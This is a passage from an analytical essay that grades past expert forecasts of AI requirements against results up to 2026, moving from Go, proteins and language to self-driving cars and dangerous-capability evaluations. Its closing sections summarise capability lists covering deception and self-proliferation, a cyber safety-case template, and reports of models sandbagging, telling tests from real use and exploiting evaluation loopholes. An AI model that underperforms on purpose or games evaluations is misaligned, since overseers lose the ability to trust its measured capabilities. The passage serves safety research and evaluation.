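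A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. They therefore reached gold without searching in a formal language, which had at first been needed for silver.

Google DeepMind worked on mathematics directly rather than relying on scale alone, but it used general methods instead of a separate reasoning module. According to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), it gave the model extra reinforcement learning with theorem-proving data, and also supplied a collection of good solutions and some general tips.

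Olympiad problems have known solutions that contestants are expected to find within hours. In 2026, AI systems also solved problems that nobody had solved before. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), says the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859.

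Formal methods are still in use. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). This code shows that formal methods are useful for verifying a proof, but not that the model needed them to find it. They could also have helped during training, when developers can use a proof checker to reward correct proofs. The role of formal methods in research mathematics is therefore undecided.

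### How often models guess

The experts described uncertainty estimation as the ability to represent and consider different types of uncertainty. One practical sign of it is whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures with a set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

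| Model | Setting | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4% |

The first figure is from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the others are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

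The rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly and has a guessing rate *g*, it gives wrong answers to

(1 − *a*) × *g*

of all questions. Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, the first is wrong on about 30% of all questions, while the second, with a rate of 4%, is wrong on 2%.

A low rate alone doesn't prove that a model can judge its own uncertainty, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The model must also answer the questions it can get right. Still, all four models use deep learning, so deep learning doesn't make a high rate unavoidable. A more likely cause is training that rewards a model for attempting an answer.

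The test also covers only one type of uncertainty. Declining to give a date one doesn't know is easier to check than giving a sensible probability for next year's election. I would call this item partly, and very unevenly, achieved.

### Analogies, causes and learning from few examples

Leech and colleagues include recognising analogies among the skills that emerged in language models. But they report that on most tasks, the performance of models in 2023 fell by 20% to 60% when researchers used problems constructed to be unlike the training data. That matters especially for analogies, which are meant to carry an idea over to something unfamiliar. The ability seems to have co-emerged to some degree, but these results are too old to be much evidence about the models of 2026.

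The experts use "causal reasoning" to mean detecting causes in data and generalising from them. A language model can produce the statement that smoking causes cancer because many people have written it. This doesn't show that the model could discover such a relationship. A fairer test would be to give the model measurements from an invented system with meaningless variable names, then ask what would happen if someone changed one variable. Without such results, the item stays undecided.

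Efficient learning needs two scores, one for learning from a prompt and one for training. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their parameters, which Leech and colleagues call in-context learning. This ability came from general training, and it is arguably a form of "meta-learning", or learning how to learn, which is another item on the list. Training is still extremely inefficient by human standards. Language models train on billions of words, far more than a child needs to learn to speak, and a Dota 2 system took 45,000 years of practice to reach a professional level.

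The pessimists were right that scaling is expensive. Leech and colleagues report that models had kept improving as training computation grew about a hundred-million-fold. A method that needs such increases clearly fails the experts' item "scalability", which requires progress without disproportionately more data and computation. But developers were willing to pay for the increases, and in that sense they bypassed the item for the abilities that have arrived so far.

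The same is true of interpretability, the ability to understand a network well enough to manipulate what happens inside it. Researchers can now do this for some features of chess and protein networks, as the earlier experiments showed. But developers have improved large language models even though nobody can explain one as a whole.

"Metric identification" means finding a measure of success that leads a system to do a task in the intended way. Leech and colleagues describe an OpenAI robot that people trained by judging its movements from a fixed viewpoint. It learned to put its hand between the camera and a ball, so that it only seemed to grasp the ball. People chose this flawed measure. A system capable of metric identification would have to choose a better one itself.

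| Item | Verdict in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Co-emerged | GPT-2 wrote grammatical text without a grammar module |
| Reading comprehension | Co-emerged, on weak evidence | Models summarise well, but may know the text from other sources |
| Visual question answering | Present, partly built in | Developers added image input and trained on images |
| Mathematical reasoning | Present, partly through targeted training | Models won olympiad gold and solved open problems |
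| Uncertainty estimation | Partly present | Leading models' guessing rates range from 4% to 59% |
| Analogical reasoning | Co-emerged, on weak evidence | Performance fell on unfamiliar problems |
| Causal reasoning | Undecided | Knowledge of causes from text is not a test of finding them |
| Efficient learning from a prompt | Co-emerged | Models use a few examples without further training |
| Efficient learning during training | Missing | Training still takes enormous amounts of data |
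| Scalability | Bypassed so far | Developers paid for disproportionate increases |
| Interpretability | Bypassed so far | Models improved although people understand little of them |
| Metric identification | Undecided | Systems exploit poor measures, which doesn't test whether they can choose good ones |
| Conscious perception | Undecided | Nobody has an agreed test |
| Continual learning | Missing | Models do not keep learning from their work as people do |

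### The order that the 2020 map implied

Cremer and Whittlestone also wanted to identify milestones that would lead to others, which they called canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air. In their method, experts draw an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the early warning signs.

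In their trial of the method, they drew the arrows themselves and did not give them different strengths. They called the results preliminary and presented the map as one of many possible ones. It produced two warning signs:

- **Symbol-like representations:** abstract, discrete representations whose parts a system can separate and recombine. Arrows led from here to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
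- **Flexible memory:** the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it and update it. Arrows led from here to continual learning, learning from changing data, reinterpretation, analogical reasoning and acting in environments with long delays before a reward.

The 2021 version adds a third sign, the ability to reason about things that are not visible, such as other people's intentions. It also outlines how to find warning signs for election manipulation that uses language models.

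The arrows are hard to refute because they represent only increases in probability. But Cremer and Whittlestone give stronger reasons for some of them. They argue, for example, that an agent must be able to store, retrieve and modify earlier data to learn continuously. A system that learned continuously without this ability would show that the arrow is wrong.

So far the record contains no clear case of this kind. Large language models can now write grammatically and reason mathematically, but nobody has established whether they have symbol-like representations. Developers did not build such representations in, though they may have formed during training, as some grammatical information did in BERT. In that case the arrow could be correct and still be useless as a warning, because the representations would be harder to detect than the abilities they were supposed to warn of. Anyone could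 see that GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences, but finding a discrete, recombinable representation inside it would have taken years of research.

Models do a little better on flexible memory. They can store and retrieve information within a conversation and recognise some analogies, but they are much worse at updating what they know from one job to the next. Continual learning is also still missing. This fits the arrow between flexible memory and continual learning, but only weakly, since any two missing abilities would fit equally well.

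The actual order suggests instead that models gain abilities first where training can draw on plentiful text or quick feedback. Ordinary text contains grammar and factual knowledge, and a computer can often check the answers to mathematics problems. Learning a particular job over several months provides neither a large body of text nor quick feedback. The experts listed this difficulty under "navigating brittle environments", which lack clear reward signals, and "metric identification", but they included neither among the warning signs.

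### Continual learning as the live test

A new employee makes mistakes, learns colleagues' preferences and is much more useful after six months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can read notes about earlier work, but the work itself doesn't change the network. Leech and colleagues, reviewing research up to January 2023, wrote that most systems lacked continual learning.

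Developers could keep training the model on everything it does, but new training can damage old abilities, which is why OpenAI Five kept practising against older opponents. Arranging similar practice for every skill of a general-purpose assistant is much harder.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this the main argument for longer timelines in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). Patel compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one, a method by which nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions. In Patel's view, models that start afresh each time cannot replace most office workers, even if they do many individual tasks well.

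In November 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gave a very different forecast. Patel recalls thinking earlier that year that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel changed this forecast partly after watching progress in "verifiable domains", where answers can be checked. In September, Patel had discussed with the researcher Noam Brown what the "explosion of maths progress" suggests about automating AI research (*Noam Brown*, 2026).

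The missing component still seems to be missing. Eleven days after the essay, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still held that models lack "basic learning capabilities" and that this makes them less productive. Patel also rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

These views are consistent if most jobs require continual learning but AI research doesn't. AI research includes many experiments with measurable results, so a model with good notes might do it well without remembering last month's experiments. Automated researchers might then find a way to make models learn continuously. If they did, the pessimists' build-first claim would be right about continual learning, because the automated researchers would have worked on it as a separate problem.

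But doing AI research may depend on the missing ability. People become good researchers partly by learning over years which ideas tend to fail, and they leave much of this out of their notes. Progress in mathematics is an imperfect guide here, because a proof can be correct even if its author learned nothing from earlier attempts.

Forecasters still disagree about the pace of AI progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam.

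That forecast comes close to a test of continual learning if the games are new and long and the developers don't train the system on them first. The system would have to get better at a game over many hours of play and keep what it learned between sessions. If it managed this with notes alone, the saxophone argument would be much weaker. A similar test at work would be to keep a model in one job for six months without retraining and compare its improvement with a new employee's.

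## What the scores add up to and how selection distorts them

Cremer's list was about a kind of machine that has no agreed test. Each of the five solved tasks has a finished system to examine, so adding up their scores makes more sense.

Experts named 42 components for these tasks, counting each split item as two. Italics mark abilities and kinds of knowledge that a system could also show in a different task. The rest are methods, designs or data sources. "Vague" marks an item with no agreed test for whether a system has it.

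| Component | Task | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written modules for capture and connection | Go | Bypassed | Strong |
| Separate tactical and strategic levels | Go | Bypassed | Strong |
| Combinatorial game theory | Go | Bypassed | Strong |
| Hand-written patterns and rules | Go | Bypassed | Strong |
| Brute-force search | Go | Bypassed | Strong |
| *Life-and-death judgement, groups of any shape* | Go | Bypassed | Strong |
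| Hierarchical reinforcement learning | Dota 2 | Bypassed | Strong |
| New learning algorithm | Dota 2 | Bypassed | Strong |
| Planning by explicit search | StarCraft II | Bypassed | Strong |
| Task decomposition into modules | StarCraft II | Bypassed | Strong |
| *Quick learning between games* | StarCraft II | Bypassed | Strong |
| *Opponent modelling during play* | StarCraft II | Bypassed | Moderate |
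| Hand-built energy function | Proteins | Bypassed | Strong |
| Search through many candidate shapes | Proteins | Bypassed | Strong |
| Templates | Proteins | Bypassed | Strong |
| *Knowledge of folding pathways* | Proteins | Bypassed | Moderate |
| Common sense entered by hand | Language | Bypassed | Strong |
| Separate modules for the classical pipeline | Language | Bypassed | Strong |
| Hybrid architecture | Language | Bypassed | Strong |
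| *Common sense, for grammatical text* | Language | Bypassed | Moderate |
| *Link between words and the world, for fluent text* (vague) | Language | Bypassed | Moderate |
| *Life-and-death judgement, ordinary positions* | Go | Co-emerged | Weak |
| *Influence and territory* | Go | Co-emerged | Weak |
| *Long-term planning* (vague) | Dota 2 | Co-emerged | Weak |
| *Resource management* | StarCraft II | Co-emerged | Weak |
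| *Use of charge and hydrophobicity* | Proteins | Co-emerged | Strong |
| *Knowledge of the world, for useful conversation* (vague) | Language | Co-emerged | Weak |
| *Grammatical information* | Language | Co-emerged | Weak |
| Knowledge from human play | Go | Needed at first | Strong |
| Selective search | Go | Needed | Moderate |
| Covariation through alignments, for hard proteins | Proteins | Needed | Moderate |
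| Large sequence databases | Proteins | Needed | Moderate |
| Archive of solved structures | Proteins | Needed | Moderate |
| Communication between heroes | Dota 2 | Undecided | – |
| *Long-term planning* (vague) | StarCraft II | Undecided | – |
| *Decision making under uncertainty* (vague) | StarCraft II | Undecided | – |
| *Spatial and temporal reasoning* (vague) | StarCraft II | Undecided | – |
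| *Collaboration* | StarCraft II | Undecided | – |
| Knowledge from human play | StarCraft II | Undecided | – |
| *General energy function, learned* | Proteins | Undecided | – |
| *Causal models, intuitive theories, compositionality and learning to learn* (vague) | Language | Undecided | – |
| *Explicit knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models* (vague) | Language | Undecided | – |

### The totals under three readings

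Experts rarely specified which kind of claim they were making, so we count the same items under each reading. As before, co-emerged items count only against build-first claims, items that were needed at first count only against necessity claims, and bypassed items count against both. Diagnostic claims make sense only for the 20 items in italics.

Some items are also nearly identical. Hand-built modules or levels appear five times, hand-written knowledge and large explicit searches three times each, and adapting to an opponent and using related protein sequences twice each.

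| Claim | All items | Without the 8 vague items | Similar items also merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 22 refuted, 11 standing, 9 undecided | 21 refuted, 9 standing, 4 undecided | 12 refuted, 8 standing, 4 undecided |
| Build-first | 28 refuted, 5 standing, 9 undecided | 25 refuted, 5 standing, 4 undecided | 16 refuted, 4 standing, 4 undecided |
| Diagnostic | 6 refuted, 7 standing, 7 undecided | 5 refuted, 5 standing, 2 undecided | 4 refuted, 5 standing, 2 undecided |

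Between half and three fifths of the necessity claims fail, as do between two thirds and three quarters of the build-first claims. If we exclude undecided items, 80% to 85% of the build-first claims fail.

The build-first total is more reliable than the total for necessity claims. Six of the seven co-emerged verdicts rest on weak evidence. If those six abilities turned out to be absent, the build-first claims would still be false, but the number of refuted necessity claims would rise from 22 to 28.

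Experts did better at naming abilities than at naming ways to build a system. Among the items with a clear verdict, the systems lacked 6 of the 13 abilities and did not use 15 of the 20 methods, designs and data sources.

Five build-first claims still stand. Four concern data (human Go games, alignments, sequence databases and the archive of protein structures), and the fifth concerns selective search in Go. Counting all five is slightly generous to the experts, because Dill and MacCallum wanted the field to depend less on the archive.

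The 42 items amount to far fewer than 42 independent tests. They come from a small number of works, and neural networks solved all five tasks, with DeepMind building three of those networks. If learning makes hand-built modules unnecessary in Go, the same result in StarCraft is not very surprising.

### What the lists left out

The verdicts on the five tasks include eleven further entries for things the experts' lists missed or barely mentioned. Scale is the clearest example, since both OpenAI Five and the language models depended on it. OpenAI Five's early success led Irpan to raise an estimate of how much hardware, rather than software, limits AI progress from 50% to 60%. Irpan cited a growing number of results in which standard methods "just work" at the right scale.

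Large data sets also recur, although experts foresaw some of them, such as the StarCraft replays that Ontañón and colleagues wanted to use. The games were also easy to simulate. A company can run thousands of copies of Dota 2 at once, and practice in a copy is exactly like playing the real game. Nobody had such a simulator for proteins or conversation, but large archives of sequences, structures and text already existed.

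Each task therefore had a source of training examples that took few resources to use. This is a property of the task, not the system, which may be why people listing what a system needs tended to overlook it.

The need for stable training is even easier to overlook. Someone who had never trained a system on this scale would have had little reason to list safeguards such as OpenAI Five's limit on each update or its practice games against older versions of itself.

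### Three explanations of the errors

One possible explanation is that experts list the steps people take to do a task. This fits the calls for opponent modelling in StarCraft and common sense in language. Bouzy's experiment with strong and weak Go players suggests that people are also poor at reporting their own steps.

Proteins provide a test of the explanation, because no person predicts their shapes by eye. Systems bypassed four of the eight protein items with a clear verdict, a smaller share than the 17 of 25 for the other tasks. The protein experts had looked to nature, where physical forces fold the chain, and Hsu had looked to Deep Blue. All three cases fit a broader version of the explanation, in which experts generalise from whatever already does the task or something like it.

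Another explanation is that experts list the problems of their own subfield. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that machine learning researchers may overrate the areas they work on, and that experts from other fields may not know what current systems can do. Irpan jokes that everyone in reinforcement learning eventually decides that the field must solve hierarchy and exploration. Lenat had already started a project to enter common sense by hand when he argued for that approach. Hsu, a chip designer, thought Go needed faster chips.

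These examples don't show whether the experts' work shaped their views of what a task requires, or the reverse. Lenat may have started Cyc because he already thought hand-entered knowledge was essential. A better test would be to ask specialists from several subfields what the same unsolved task requires, then check whether each group favoured its own work.

Experts may also list the limits of current methods. Cremer invited this in her interviews by asking questions such as "what do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?" Cremer and Whittlestone defend the approach on the grounds that researchers know the methods they use every day better than they know the path to human-level AI. But more training can remove a real limit. This explanation fits the Dota 2 forecasts well, since earlier systems had struggled with long games, but it fits Go badly, because Go programs of the time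 already had the tactical modules that Bouzy and Cazenave called unavoidable.

Copying an existing solution covers the most cases, but all three explanations are easy to fit to errors that we already know about.

### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers a more general account. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, starts from the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually work as if their computing budget were fixed, which makes human knowledge look like the best way to improve a system. Sutton then gives four premises drawn from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision:

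1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can hold back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in methods of discovery rather than the things that people have discovered.

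The essay appeared in March 2019, a month before OpenAI Five beat the world champions, so several of the tasks are a fair test of the essay. The lists support its first premise. The second is too strong, since the program that Bouzy based on expert players' accounts did poorly. OpenAI Five and the language models fit the fourth premise well, but AlphaStar fits it less well because it relied on human replays throughout its training.

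AlphaFold 2 is the hardest case for Sutton. It learned from data, but its designers also built in a good deal of geometry, including rotational symmetry. Sutton had named symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. Later systems dropped the built-in rotational symmetry, as the third premise would suggest. But Sutton doesn't say how long the long run is, so his defenders can always say that computation has yet to overtake a built-in part that still helps. Forecasters usually want to know when the first system will succeed, and built-in knowledge that helps only in the short run may greatly affect that date.

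The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design had moved rather than disappeared. The networks that had transformed computer vision worked partly because people designed them to recognise an object anywhere in an image. People also chose the networks' structure, labelled their training data and designed special chips to run them. One network misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks says that putting such knowledge into training labels still counts as building it in.

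The unlisted entries give Brooks considerable support. Eight of the eleven consist largely of human design or human data:

- **Dota 2:** rewards, scripts and surgery
- **StarCraft II:** the league, and the replays that guided exploration
- **Proteins:** the pair table with its triangle updates, and rotational symmetry
- **Language:** instruction tuning and preference training

Brooks was less successful in arguing that rising costs made the approach unsustainable. Developers have kept paying them.

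Sutton and Brooks can both be right, because Sutton is mainly concerned with what works best in the end and Brooks with the total effort and resources needed to get there. For a forecaster, Brooks's point means that crossing a component off a list doesn't save all the time it would have taken to build, because some of that work has to be done elsewhere.

### Selection effects in the record

The five tasks are on the list because systems solved them. A task that really depends on a component nobody can build stays unsolved, so it is never counted.

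A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose experts make build-first claims about 100 tasks, and half of the claims are true. After some years, systems have solved 40 of the 50 tasks where the claim was false, but only 10 of the 50 where it was true, because those required more research. Among the 50 solved tasks, 80% of the claims were false, about the same as in the real record, although the experts were right half the time.

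Some unsolved tasks look like successes for the pessimists. In January 2018, Brooks predicted that no robot able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, would be in use before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he says he knows of no solid demonstration of even one of these tasks. Brooks is grading his own forecasts, but a record made up only of solved tasks would leave out cases like this.

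Bold statements are also more likely to be remembered. People still quote Fotland's dismissal of brute-force search in Go, but they probably wouldn't quote a colleague who thought it merely unpromising. This makes past experts look more confident than they were. Full surveys such as Bouzy and Cazenave's are better evidence, but item-by-item scores still don't show how sure the authors were of each item.

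Counting items also hides disagreement among experts. Weaver, Schaeffer and colleagues, and the optimists among Cremer's experts all expected simple or existing methods to make substantial progress, so it is too simple to say that experts were wrong. But the dissenters who turned out to be right are easier to pick out in hindsight. In 2007 it would have been hard to know which parts of Hsu's forecast would prove correct.

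Hindsight can also bias verdicts of co-emergence. Once a system succeeds, researchers can look for a familiar ability in many parts of the network, and they are more likely to publish if they find it. Scorers gain further freedom if they can split an item afterwards. Life-and-death judgement, for example, became one co-emerged item and one bypassed item only after researchers discovered that KataGo misjudges rings. It would be better to decide before training which intervention would show that an ability is present, and what result would count against it.

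### Self-driving cars as a comparison

The early checklist for driving has held up much better. In 2007 Carnegie Mellon University's car, Boss, won the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars on a course with traffic, run by the US military research agency DARPA. Urmson's *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* set out the team's lessons a year later. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, now runs the leading US robotaxi service.

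| The Boss team's lessons in 2008 | Waymo's service in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cars need better sensors than those on sale | Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers |
| A stored map can replace working out the road's shape | Detailed maps, used alongside the sensors |
| Cars need a richer representation of their surroundings | Learned representations, plus explicit objects and road features |
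| Nobody knows how to verify such a system | Simulation, an AI critic and a separate check on board |
| Remote human help would make cars simpler | Staff who can tell a car what to do |
| Cars may manage without the subtler social cues | A vision-language model helps to interpret hand signals |

The team had learned some of this from experience. Boss identified vehicles only by where they were and whether they had recently moved, so it waited as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. Without its system for locating itself on the stored map, it would probably have spent a significant part of the race off the road or in the wrong lane.

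The left-hand column contains little about learning. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models and tests its software over tens of billions of simulated miles. That is close to what Sutton would predict. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the system also keeps explicit representations of objects and roads, partly so that a separate program can check each planned path.

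This does not prove that driving requires the listed components. Urmson went on to lead Google's project, so Waymo may contain some of them because people who wrote the list also helped build the system. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes rivals, including Tesla and Wayve, that want a single network to turn sensor data directly into steering. Waymo says it tried such systems and they did not meet its safety standard, but Axios points out that the standard also favours Waymo's head start.

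Progress was slow, and the project took about 17 years to reach its present size of roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In September 2026 it completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). One likely reason for the slow progress is that driving had no cheap, exact simulator like those for games. A learner could not crash a real car thousands of times, and a recording of past traffic cannot reproduce how other road users would react.

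The task also became easier. Brooks (2026) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "self-driving" once meant a private car that needed no driver, on board or remote. It now usually means a taxi service, and Waymo's cars can ask people for help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but so many asked for human confirmation that replies were delayed and some cars blocked the streets. The Boss team had warned in 2008 that remote help would work only if cars did not ask too often.

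If we count the sensors, maps, richer representation and remote help as build-first claims that still stand, and the other two items as undecided, the share refuted, among build-first claims with a clear verdict, falls from 85% to 76%. That drop comes from a single list of six items, and a different sixth task could have raised the share instead.

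## Checklists for biological, cyber and AI research capabilities

Besides the tasks people wanted AI to do, from Go to driving, researchers have made lists for tasks they fear it will do, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to build weapons. These researchers look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable large-scale harm.

### The nine capabilities listed in 2023

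Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, named nine:

- **Cyber-offence:** finding and exploiting weaknesses in software or hardware
- **Deception:** making people believe false statements, and keeping track of what to withhold
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** changing what people believe and do
- **Political strategy:** gaining influence in situations with many actors
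- **Weapons acquisition:** getting hold of weapons or helping to build new ones
- **Long-horizon planning:** making plans with many steps and adapting them to obstacles
- **AI development:** building or improving other AI systems
- **Situational awareness:** knowing that it is a model, and telling a test from real use
- **Self-proliferation:** escaping from its local environment and paying for the computing power to run other AI systems

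The list mixes tasks, such as cyber-offence, with components that might help with many tasks, such as long-horizon planning. AI systems solved earlier tasks without many of the items experts had listed as requirements, which suggests more caution about the components than about the tasks.

Shevlane and colleagues also note that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that the model lacks. AlphaGo, by contrast, had to choose every move itself. Someone planning an attack can do whatever the model can't, so a model may be dangerous without having every capability the attack requires.

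"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own. The paper acknowledges that testers cannot foresee every route to harm and may miss abilities that a model already has. For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. Some abilities also appear only in larger models, so tests on small ones may not reveal them.

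*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a more recent list, which includes capability, autonomy and access to the outside world. The paper adds that these properties are not "a universal checklist", because people can cause severe harm by misusing a system with little autonomy.

### Language models and election manipulation

In the 2021 version of their milestone map, Cremer and Whittlestone had already considered how to anticipate one harm from language models, the manipulation of elections. They described the steps without carrying them out:

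1. Interview people who run online political campaigns about the technical limits they face.
2. Suppose they answer that voters stop chatting once they notice that they are talking to a bot. Ask experts on language which advances would make bots more convincing.
3. Have the experts map these advances in the same way as the milestones, to find the warning signs.

Their example of a possible warning sign is sentiment analysis, which means detecting the opinions or emotions in a text.

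By 2025, general training had produced a model, GPT-4.5, that could pass for a person in Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats. Its developers had not needed to solve sentiment analysis as a separate problem first. That would refute a claim that sentiment analysis had to be built first, but Cremer and Whittlestone offered the example only as an illustration.

It is less clear that manipulating elections required more convincing bots. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence. But a campaign also has to reach voters and hold their attention, and Cremer and Whittlestone noted that researchers disputed how much earlier algorithmic campaigns had achieved.

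### A cyber inability argument, step by step

AI companies use lists of dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

A developer can turn such a framework into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer divides this claim into several capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model has not crossed them.

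Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show in detail how this could work for cyberattacks:

1. **Objective.** The developer sets out to show that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. For familiar kinds of attack, it can test the model. For new kinds, it monitors how people use the model and prepares to take it offline quickly.
2. **Risk models.** Each risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the model helps a technical person without security expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer tests at least the easiest routes to harm. If the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.
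3. **Proxy tasks.** The developer cannot test the model on a real power station, so it uses "capture the flag" exercises. In these, the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. To know which score would be worrying, the developer also has to measure how people at each level do with only an internet search to help them.
4. **Evaluation.** The model attempts the exercises alone, with some human oversight, or as an assistant to human participants. The evaluators also have to show that they got the best performance they could out of it, for example by giving it tools and further training.

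If the scores stay below the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that this risk model is not a concern.

Goemans and colleagues also list ways each step can fail. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may overlook a risk model. A company keen to release its model may choose exercises that the model does badly. A state with a private collection of software vulnerabilities could use it to train the model better than the evaluators did. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

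The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be able to do this. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations.

The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each a probability instead. For example, if a safety case depended on ten independent claims and each were 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

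I think the step from easy attacks to hard ones is the weakest, because it assumes that AI finds the same things hard as people do. AlphaGo Zero mastered much of Go before it learned ladders, which human beginners learn early. Bengio and colleagues describe models that answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. The template still has an advantage over a list of components. It tests the model on something close to the task, so the developer doesn't need to know which components the task requires.

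These arguments now influence real decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. This finding does not mean that the risk was high.

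### Cyberattacks and the need for data, expertise and resources

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that sophisticated uses of AI in cyberattacks would very probably remain limited to attackers with good training data, expertise in both AI and cybersecurity, and plenty of resources. The NCSC thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

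They considered data the main obstacle. For example, AI might write malicious software that security filters miss, but only after training on good examples of software exploits. They thought it realistic that some highly capable states had large enough collections.

They expected AI to help novices most with phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. They expected it to give novices no help with lateral movement, which means spreading through a network after breaking in.

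The analysts forecast only about two years ahead, assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and thought the barriers might matter less as better models spread. In a follow-up covering the period to 2027, the NCSC expected AI tools to make intrusion possible for a wider range of states and other groups. Results from later in 2026 therefore test whether the components are necessary, not whether the original forecast was right.

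In 2025, Anthropic reported two cases of misuse of its commercial model Claude. A criminal who apparently could not have written working ransomware unaided used Claude to develop it and then sold it. A Chinese state-backed group had Claude carry out most of the steps in a spying campaign, while people made the main decisions. The group did not have to train a model on its own exploits.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The company said it had not trained the model specifically to do this. It attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which would mean the ability co-emerged with them.

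Data was still necessary, but the attackers didn't have to collect it themselves because an AI company had already done the training. A forecaster who asks only what attackers have can miss this.

Bengio and colleagues also see growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks. They cite security analyses by AI companies, each of which mainly sees what its own customers do. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers are much harder to observe, so the known cases may not be typical.

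| Component | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own exploit data | Bypassed in the reported cases | The attackers used a commercial model |
| Expertise in AI | Bypassed, on weak evidence | They did not have to train a model, though few cases are public |
| Expertise in cybersecurity | Bypassed for ransomware in one case, undecided for advanced attacks | The spying group probably had experts |
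| Large resources | Undecided | The spying group had a state behind it, and the AI company had paid for the training |

### Biology and hands-on knowledge

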